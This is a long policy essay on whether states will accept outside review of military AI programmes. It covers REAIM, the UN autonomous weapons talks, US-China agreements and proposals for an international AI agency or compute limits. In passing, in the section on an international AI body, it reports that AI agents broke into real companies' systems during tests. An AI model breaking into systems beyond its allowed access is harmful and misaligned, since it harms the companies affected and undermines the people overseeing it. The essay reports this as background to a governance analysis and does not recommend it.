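| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Russia, China |
| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | Russia, China |
| REAIM principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | United States, China |

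States that endorse the Political Declaration say they will review the legality of their systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test the systems thoroughly and be able to switch off one that behaves in unintended ways. Each government carries out these checks itself. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version of November 2023 left this out.

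The A Coruña text contained 20 principles, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. One encouraged states to share information on their national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security", which is the closest any of the summit texts came to providing for review. A state that followed this principle might explain which office had approved its military training cluster, but would not have to disclose the cluster's size or purpose.

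Support fell as the commitments became more specific. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also attributed the drop to tension between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them if their adversaries do not.

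The Dutch government also set up the Global Commission on REAIM, a group of outside experts. Its September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, argued that legal and ethical requirements should shape a military AI system from the design stage onwards. The commission could advise governments but had no right to examine their systems.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. A second resolution a year later provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. States decide what to say in such exchanges, and nobody has the authority to demand an answer.

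UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June 2026 and launched a forum on military AI in October. According to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, the centre is the UN's first permanent platform on these issues and has received money from all five major nuclear powers. Those countries currently agree on little, but they may have been willing to fund the centre partly because neither it nor the forum has any regulatory power.

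UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. A separate, more definite project at the centre will consult defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors, and produce voluntary guidelines for industry. The project at least addresses the companies whose design decisions shape military systems.

### The autonomous weapons talks

The most formal negotiations cover only autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

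At the previous review conference, in December 2021, a majority wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking negotiations. The conference settled for ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals", if there was money for them.

Support for new rules has since grown. In 2021, Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries calling for new law. On 29 October 2026, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 163 states voted for a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. These figures somewhat overstate the growth in support,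 because voting for a resolution commits a government to less than demanding a treaty in its own name. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, a position the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls calculated ambiguity.

The resolution could not oblige anyone to negotiate. The decision on whether to negotiate belonged to the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November with a video message from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calling for binding rules (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

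The main proposals before the conference were far apart:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted binding rules within a year.
- The United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

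After five days, the conference agreed that experts would spend two more years on an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the others accepted "develop". WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, another Associated Press story, gives the verb as "elaborate". Under either wording, a state that opposes binding rules has not promised to accept any.

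Under the consensus rule, a single objection can block a text, so delegates weaken it until nobody objects. States that are content with no rules have the least reason to compromise. An autonomous weapon is allowed until states agree to restrict it, so deadlock favours whoever is building one. On the Joint Commission, the need for consensus had the opposite effect, because Iran could not start certain projects until the others agreed.

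The rule also hinders more modest work. A review conference is supposed to examine how members are carrying out the existing convention, but procedural disagreements prevented this in November. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the omission "very unfortunate", Africanews reported. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia was fighting over procedure to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference, which may have contributed to the disagreements.

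Human Rights Watch has proposed writing a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A majority could then set strict rules without Russian or American consent. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of the earlier treaties.

Even a strong treaty might not create a reviewing body. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects they cannot adequately predict or control, ban those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. Someone would have to see a state's plans to know whether it was complying, but the public arguments in November were about whether the rules should be binding, with little discussion of who would check. A treaty like this would also exclude decision support systems such as Maven.

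### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China took their first joint position on military AI in November 2024. According to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary included the same point. Neither government offered a way to check the other's nuclear command systems.

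On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters in New York that Washington had proposed a mechanism for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). President Trump ruled out anything stronger before his summit with Xi that week. He wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

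The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the official American account of the summit, covers AI in two short bullet points, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints. It reports that the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due by November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is the same in substance but keeps the term "artificial intelligence".

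Neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. These gaps make it unclear whether the channel belongs on the ladder. If each side must report serious failures in its own military systems, the other will learn something about its programme, but if each can choose what to mention, the channel is only a means of communication. In either case, it is designed for reporting failures that have already happened, not for disclosing plans.

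Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in ways that differ in meaning. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved.

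Accounts of the agreement between Trump and Xi on human control of military AI differ. One version could restrict a drone that picks its own target, while another could let a general order an offensive and leave every strike within it to machines. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, so there is no text to settle which version is correct. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which does not single out military decisions. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

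The same day, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a joint "peace declaration" that promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to FBC News' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is better evidence of how Washington treats outside restrictions on its own systems. The company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted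 that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). An international body with foreign members and wider demands would probably meet more resistance than an American supplier asking for two limits, although it could point to a treaty that the government had signed.

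### The argument over gradual talks

Supporters of small steps argue that rivals can take them before they trust each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes this case for the incident channel in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Sun argues that the two governments need only recognise that they share some vulnerabilities, and that named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures could then help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Arthur Salter's experience with Allied shipping lends some support to this argument, since officials who already knew each other could settle problems before their governments had taken public positions, but those officials represented allies rather than rivals.

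The autonomous weapons talks have also progressed, though slowly. In 2021 the review conference could agree only to consider proposals, but in 2026 it agreed to produce an instrument. According to Anews, Nakamitsu insisted that a binding treaty was still possible and urged states to pursue the strongest instrument they could.

Critics reply that armies are adopting the technology faster than diplomats can agree on wording. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talking about the weapons. In Ukraine, many drones already use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to a target, according to Mother Jones. The magazine also cites a UN finding that drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. That figure covers drones of every kind, so it is weak evidence about autonomous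 ones. Campaigners say that drones able to strike independently have appeared only in some instances so far. The timing still matters because governments will find it harder to give up a weapon that their forces already depend on.

The incident channel has also raised doubts. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the channel is easy to achieve but asks whether the two sides will use it effectively, and notes that it leaves out the private companies that build the models. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

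As critics say, the talks have not visibly slowed any military programme. The critics prefer a treaty among willing countries, which would be quicker but would probably leave out those with the largest programmes. Gradual talks keep those countries involved, which has some value, but REAIM's experience suggests that they may leave once the commitments become specific. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Some governments want to go further, and in September 2026, 21 of them called for a new international body.

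## Proposals for an international AI body and their reach over military programmes

The leaders who called for a new international AI body in September 2026 did not mention armed forces. More detailed proposals for such a body mostly cover companies and the training of frontier models. They would affect military programmes mainly because armies use the same models and chips.

The idea predates the September statement. In spring 2023 OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported it. Less than a year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, judged that the search for a single institution had faded because the problems and the parties were too varied and relations between governments too poor. By 2026 AI agents had broken into real companies'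 systems during tests, and heads of government took up the idea again.

### The September statement

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the statement on 21 September. Its text, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) puts the count at 21 countries by the next day and notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the statement by late October, according to a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

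The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to agree common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, Anews reported. Guterres welcomed the call, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

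The world leaders' call is a request to consider an institution, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Even the most concrete proposed power, to convene states, would apply only after a model had crossed a threshold and someone had told the institution. A company that sells its models has some reason to publicise what they can do, but a military laboratory usually has reasons to keep its models' capabilities secret.

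The statement neither includes nor exempts military programmes. This omission probably made signing easier for countries such as Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones.

On 9 November, France, five other governments and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a related agreement, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format. National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards and oversee compliance. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A government that evaluated a model for its own armed forces could presumably withhold the results as sensitive.

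### Belfield's four institutions

A much fuller plan comes from the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that would build on one another:

1. National regulators would make companies report very large training runs in advance, and might later have to approve them.
2. An International AI Agency would develop common standards, monitor whether countries and companies meet them, and spread the benefits of AI.
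3. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar states without certified rules from importing the most advanced AI chips.
4. A partnership of companies and allied governments, led by the United States, would carry out the largest training runs in heavily guarded facilities.

The regulators would review runs that use more than about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A company would submit a case that its planned run was acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear power station does. If the regulator was not convinced, the run should not go ahead. This power could stop a programme before it starts, but it would belong to a national authority and apply to companies.

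The international agency would become involved a step later. At first it would compare what companies publish with their promises and with independent tests. In time it might monitor chips remotely and send auditors into data centres. Its influence would come mostly from the chip agreement, because a country that refused to meet the standards could not import the hardware needed to train frontier models.

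Belfield models the agency's mandate on the IAEA's Statute, but drops the Statute's bar on furthering military purposes. The agency would instead ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in "an unsafe or insecure manner". A well-guarded and thoroughly tested model for choosing bombing targets might meet that standard. The regulations target the five to ten largest companies, so they would cover a model like Claude before the Pentagon bought it, but it is less clear that they would cover a training cluster that a defence ministry built for itself.

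Some of the foundations have weakened since Belfield wrote. The agency was meant to develop from a network of government AI safety institutes, but the American institute has turned towards national security and competition under President Trump, according to the Perfil column *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*. China may also see little appeal in a chip agreement that develops from American export controls, or in an American-led project that leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase. Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, expects Beijing to regard any arms-control deal on powerful models as containment.

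### A standards body without inspectors

Robert Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Trager (2026) instead proposes a standards body that governments could set up within months.

His main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses whether each country's laws and regulators are effective, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey or black list. Banks then avoid listed countries because mishandling a risky client could cost them billions in fines. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to the task force's standards, although it has only 40 members.

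Trager's AI body would work in a similar way. Members would jointly adopt safety standards and write them into national law. These might ban deploying models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. The body would certify the countries that met the standards, and members would agree to trade AI technology only with those countries. It would check compliance partly with data from the companies that supply computing power.

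The threat behind this is unusually strong in theory. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, Germany supplies their optics, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply materials. Together, they could slow down even the largest AI powers by withholding these goods, much as Britain could slow down France and Italy by withholding ships in 1918. But the financial task force has never blacklisted the United States or China, and its penalties have worked best on countries that need access to dollars. South Korea also seems very unlikely to refuse memory chips to the United States, which helps defend it.

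Trager considers compliance easy to check because laws are public. Finding out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents, for example, would not take an on-site inspection. This is a sensible way to check how a country regulates an industry, but published laws reveal little about a classified programme. The title of an earlier version of the plan, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), excludes military AI.

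### Limits on computing power

A third group of proposals would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such an agreement should end, which earlier authors had mostly left open. Finke assumes that the signatories are NATO's members and China, which would leave Russia outside the agreement.

The limit would last five years. In that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to agree to these conditions. If they did not, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

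The organisation could therefore propose terms but not impose them. Finke prefers this because some governments will worry more about AI than others, and a body deciding alone might be too strict or too lax. The drawback is that the agreement ends after five years unless the parties act, so a government that wanted to be free of the limit might only have to reject every proposal until then.

A party could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events made the limit dangerous for it. Finke is thinking of a country outside the agreement suddenly obtaining enough chips to catch up. The notice period is four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size and guns of warships.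 That treaty is an odd precedent for leaving out the clause, because it let any party end it with two years' notice, and Japan did so.

Violations would have few material consequences. Finke assumes that the signatories would have no way to shut down one another's chips, so a government would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

The limit follows a 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The draft envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. According to Finke, its conditions for ending the restrictions include an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project. These conditions are much harder to meet than a five-year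 deadline, so the restrictions could last a long time.

A cap on training would apply equally to a defence ministry's cluster and a company's, unless the parties wrote in an exception. Finke does not suggest one, and lists military AI and the failure of deterrence among the dangers that governments may want to reduce. But Finke also expects that countries could keep using models at least as powerful as today's, so the cap could stop a state from building a military training cluster like the one described at the start without affecting its AI targeting system.

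Two law professors, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly, made a broader case in the online journal *Just Security*. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits can apply to deployment as well as development, and that independent auditors can check them. Controls on deployment could in principle reach a system like Maven, which a cap on training would miss. But armed forces would be less willing to accept such controls, because they guard the details of how they use a system more closely than the fact that they own one.

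### How far each plan would reach

| | September statement | Belfield's agency | Trager's standards body | Finke's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military programmes | Not mentioned | Reached where a company trains the model | Reached only through national laws and trade | Large training runs, but not the use of existing models |
| What states submit | Reports of serious incidents | Evidence that national rules meet the standards, and later access to data centres | Their laws, with data from computing and AI companies | Evidence that training stays under the limit |
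| Who decides | Left to UN members | National regulators on each run, the agency on certification | Members set standards jointly, and the body certifies countries | The parties, on the new organisation's proposal |
| Power to require changes | None | Regulators can block a company's run | The body can make certification depend on a change in the law | The treaty sets the ceiling, and the organisation only proposes terms for raising it |
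| Cost of refusing | None | No advanced chips | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Mainly a damaged reputation |

Only Trager's 2023 plan explicitly exempts military AI. The September statement does not address military AI. A cap on training compute would limit military programmes when they train models. Belfield's and Trager's proposals would affect these programmes mostly indirectly, by regulating suppliers or restricting chips.

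None of the four international bodies in the table could read a defence ministry's plan for a targeting system and send it back for changes. The national regulators in Belfield's proposal have the strongest power to block a programme. But a government that wanted a powerful military model could overrule its regulator or exempt itself, and the international agency would then have to decide whether to withdraw that country's certification. Losing certification, and with it the right to import leading chips, would threaten the United States less than almost any other country, because most of those chips are designed there.

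### China's organisation

China has gone further than the other governments in setting up its own body. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, according to the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. A year later China announced that the organization had been formed with 38 countries.

The organisation's declared purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI. Prothom Alo's *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*, the Bengali version of the Perfil column, adds that the founding members all belong to China's Belt and Road investment programme and that the organisation will finance infrastructure and transfer technology. These activities do not involve examining members' military plans. China could perhaps use them to influence smaller members, but those members could withhold very little from China.

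The National Institute for Public Policy sees the organisation as a rival to the American and British safety institutes. According to Prothom Alo, the US State Department is preparing to press American allies to choose a side. Two competing groups could each help their members regulate companies, but neither would be well placed to review the armed forces of the other's members, where outside review would be most useful.

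### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Most of these plans include comparisons with nuclear weapons. Hatz's 2025 review covers 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance, and defends the practice even though the technologies differ a great deal. Hatz argues that the failures of nuclear governance are useful to study as well as its institutions, and that the nuclear record makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. Critics have four main objections to an "IAEA for AI", and the replies vary in quality.

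One obstacle to an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency is that software spreads much more easily than uranium. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026) that verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible because advanced work may be secret, the technology has a vast number of users, and the same product can serve civilian and military purposes in many different systems.

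Belfield accepts that a finished model is intangible but says that training one takes physical resources. He expected frontier training runs by 2030 to use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4, tens of millions of chips, and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the civilian goods that exporting countries control for their nuclear uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

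This approach suits frontier training but works poorly for most military AI. An army can adapt an existing model with far less computing power, and once a model has been stolen or published, a limit on training cannot stop others from using it. Belfield admits that his plans would be much less appealing if better algorithms or distributed training made giant data centres less important. Finke expects models to keep improving under a fixed limit because developers will find better data and methods. The limit would therefore have to fall over time to keep capabilities constant, which neither the United States nor China is likely to welcome.

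Another complaint is that private companies, not governments, lead the field. The arms-control specialists Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules. Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* gives the example of the OPCW, which cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its safety tests even though it worries that AI could help people design chemical weapons.

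Belfield and Trager both answer that governments can require this of companies under national law, and need an international body only to keep national rules aligned. The commentary summarised by PYMNTS suggests that middle powers could also close their combined markets to companies that refuse testing and audits. This would put pressure on a company that sells to the public worldwide, but would do much less about a model the company supplied only to its own government.

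The fear of falling behind a rival is harder to answer. Chatham House, the London policy institute, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. It argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it. The American strategist Matthew Kroenig would rather try to win the AI race until Beijing can be trusted, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *World Roundup Trump's Axis of Ignorance*.

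Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact doesn't require trust, but does need shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Such a pact would depend on verification. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study this together, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores its possibilities and limits. Their collaboration shows that experts from both countries can discuss verification, but their governments would still have to admit outside inspectors.

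In an article summarised by Dog Shirt Daily's *Yeah, No*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose a deal that China might accept. The United States would stop using chip restrictions to hold China back, and both countries would slow frontier AI development. They concede that Chinese systems might then catch up or take the lead. Each side would get something it wants, but officials who value the American lead for military reasons would be giving it up. Finke puts that lead at about seven months. More chips would also let China's armed forces run more of the existing models, so a deal that slowed frontier training could speed up military use.

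Governments may change their minds after a disaster. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) considers how an AI crisis could lead to global coordination, and recommends preparing for such a crisis. Similarly, the Allied governments accepted a supreme commander in 1918 only when the Germans were breaking through. The effect would depend largely on the kind of crisis. An accident at a company might persuade rival governments that they face a common danger, while a successful attack with military AI could persuade each of them to build more of it.

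The remaining complaint matters most for military AI, because the IAEA does not review the weapons of the great powers. Belfield defends the Agency's record by citing its success in building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. Its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors and expanded from there, as he notes. In almost seventy years, however, they have not expanded to cover the main nuclear arsenals.

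An AI agency that started with companies could come to inspect civilian work more thoroughly and still never examine a military programme. Its founders could try to avoid this by including military training runs from the beginning, as a general limit on compute would. They would then need the consent of the United States and China at the start, and neither government has signed even a statement asking states to explore the idea.

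## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Since 1917, governments have submitted military plans, or programmes with a military use, to outside review by ten bodies or groups of bodies. Whether the United States and China might consent to such review depends partly on why those governments accepted it.

| Body | What states submitted | Decision rule | Lever | Shared enemy | Great powers bound | Duration | Plan changed against a government's first wish |
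|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme War Council | War plans | Unanimity | British ships, for American troops only | Yes | By consent | 1917 to the Armistice | Yes, American troop shipments |
| Allied Maritime Transport Council | Import programmes | Agreement among ministers | British ships | Yes | By consent | 1918–1919 | Yes, food and munitions imports |
| Combined boards | Needs for weapons, materials and food | Agreement of both countries | American production | Yes | By consent | 1942–1946 | Deliveries, but few production plans |
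| Combined Policy Committee | Atomic work and uranium needs | Agreement among members | American technology, British uranium | Until 1945 | By consent | From 1943 (right of consent lost in 1948) | No |
| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear designs and material accounts | Majority of the Board | Assistance, UN sanctions | No | Not their weapons | Since 1957 | No clear case |
| WEU arms control | Figures on weapons and budgets | Majority, varying by subject | None fixed | Yes | On paper | 1955–1986 for conventional arms | No clear case |
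| NATO planning | Forces, plans and spending | Consensus, now minus one for targets | American aid at first, later criticism | Yes | Targets only | Since 1951 | In part, defence spending in 1951–52 |
| SAFE | Purchase plans | Qualified majority | Cheap loans | Largely | Borrowers only | Since 2025 | None made public |
| OPCW | Plans for destroying or converting weapons and plants | Two-thirds, usually consensus | Loss of the plant, outside threats | No | Yes | Since 1997 | Yes, Syria's production sites |
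| Joint Commission on Iran | Reactor designs and nuclear purchases | Consensus, or five of eight on access | Sanctions relief | No | No | 2015–2025 | Yes, the Arak reactor, mostly in earlier talks |

This comparison leaves out three bodies with very broad mandates because no state ever submitted a plan to them. They are the League's Council under Article 8, the Security Council under Article 26, and the Atomic Development Authority that the United States proposed in 1946, all of which would have had to work among rival states.

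Outside the alliances, the clearest changes were in Syria and Iran, both much weaker than the governments pressing them. No great power in the table changed a major weapons programme because a body that included its rivals told it to.

### Five explanations

A common enemy probably made review easier. The Allied shipping officials lost most of their influence once the war ended, although the easing of the ship shortage may also have contributed. But a common enemy was not enough, since Haig and the US Joint Chiefs both turned down Allied requests in wartime. Syria and Iran, however, changed their plans under bodies that included their adversaries.

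Control of a scarce input explains more of the cases in the table. Britain's ships gave it influence over its allies' plans in 1918, and its uranium led the United States to resume talks in 1947. But controlling an input gives a country leverage over other countries' plans and does little to open its own plans to review. In 1942 the combined boards could not examine the American production programme, the one they most needed to see. Britain did cut its own imports in 1918, although no one could have forced it to.

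Bodies with a narrow subject that officials could count, such as tons of coal or chemical munitions, did better on the whole than the Combined Production and Resources Board, which tried to plan two war economies at once. A countable subject did not guarantee cooperation, though. Haig refused to release divisions that anyone could have counted. Counting can settle an argument about the facts, but a government still needs a reason to hand over the figures, and France did not tell the WEU how many nuclear warheads it had.

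Salter's own explanation was daily contact among officials with authority at home, and the Raw Materials Board's record supports it. The military representatives at Versailles also worked side by side, but this did not lead to any divisions being moved. Neither Syria nor Iran developed anything like Salter's circle of trusted colleagues with the governments pressing them. Contact seems to help most when governments are already fairly willing to adjust and need to find the least burdensome way to do it.

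Penalties from outside the body explain compliance in more of the cases than any other factor. Syria faced American air strikes, Iran faced sanctions, and European governments in 1951 depended on American aid. The 1918 case also fits, because most of the ships belonged to Britain rather than the Council. Such penalties have not always worked, as the return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 showed. They have also worked mainly on weaker states, and nobody had a penalty to use on Russia or the United States when they missed their deadlines for destroying chemical weapons.

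### Allies that coordinate and rivals that limit each other

Most of the successes come from alliances, where a body usually tries to get more fighting power out of the members' combined resources. An ally that accepts a change to its programme therefore shares in the benefit. Britain gave up imports in 1918 so that American soldiers could cross the Atlantic, and those soldiers helped to defend Britain. NATO mostly asks its members for larger forces, which their own generals tend to want anyway.

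A state that gives up weapons under an agreement with a rival may need them in a war against that rival. It also has to worry that the rival is cheating, which is a much more serious problem than an ally overstating its need for wheat.

The WEU and the OPCW do not fit neatly into either group. The WEU's members were allies, but they were limiting a recent enemy, and the OPCW includes rivals, though all of them had already agreed to disarm.

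*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) scores 19 agreements or groups of agreements since 1918, mostly between rivals, on how much authority each gave to the body carrying it out. The nine measures include independent staff, inspections and the power to enforce. The total score is only weakly related to success. The WEU scores 4.5 out of 9 and counts as a full success, although its agency had no enforcement authority. The Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine score 6.5 and count as a failure.

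States from outside the dispute seem to matter more. Eight of the nine agreements that involved them count as full successes, compared with one of the other ten. Some scores are debatable. For example, the 2008 ceasefire plan for Georgia counts as a success, although Russian troops stayed in two Georgian regions. Only three of the 19 agreements in Lippert's data gave a body authority to enforce the terms, and all three followed a military defeat: the settlements after the two world wars and the 1999 agreement with Yugoslavia.

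A world body for military AI would include the United States, China and Russia, each of which is developing the technology partly for use against the others. It would resemble the League's disarmament conference more than the shipping council of 1918, and few powerful states would remain outside it to reassure or penalise its members.

### Why rivals seldom accept inspection

Two rivals in an arms race could often keep the same balance of power at a lower cost by agreeing to build less. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why governments seldom do this. They consider the usual answer, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

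An inspection to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also show an enemy how to attack the base. A deal therefore needs monitoring that catches cheating often enough to deter it but does not reveal so much that the other side would do better by attacking or building up its own forces.

In the model, one state may arm in secret while the other monitors it. If the monitoring reveals nothing else of military value, a deal can hold when

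δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

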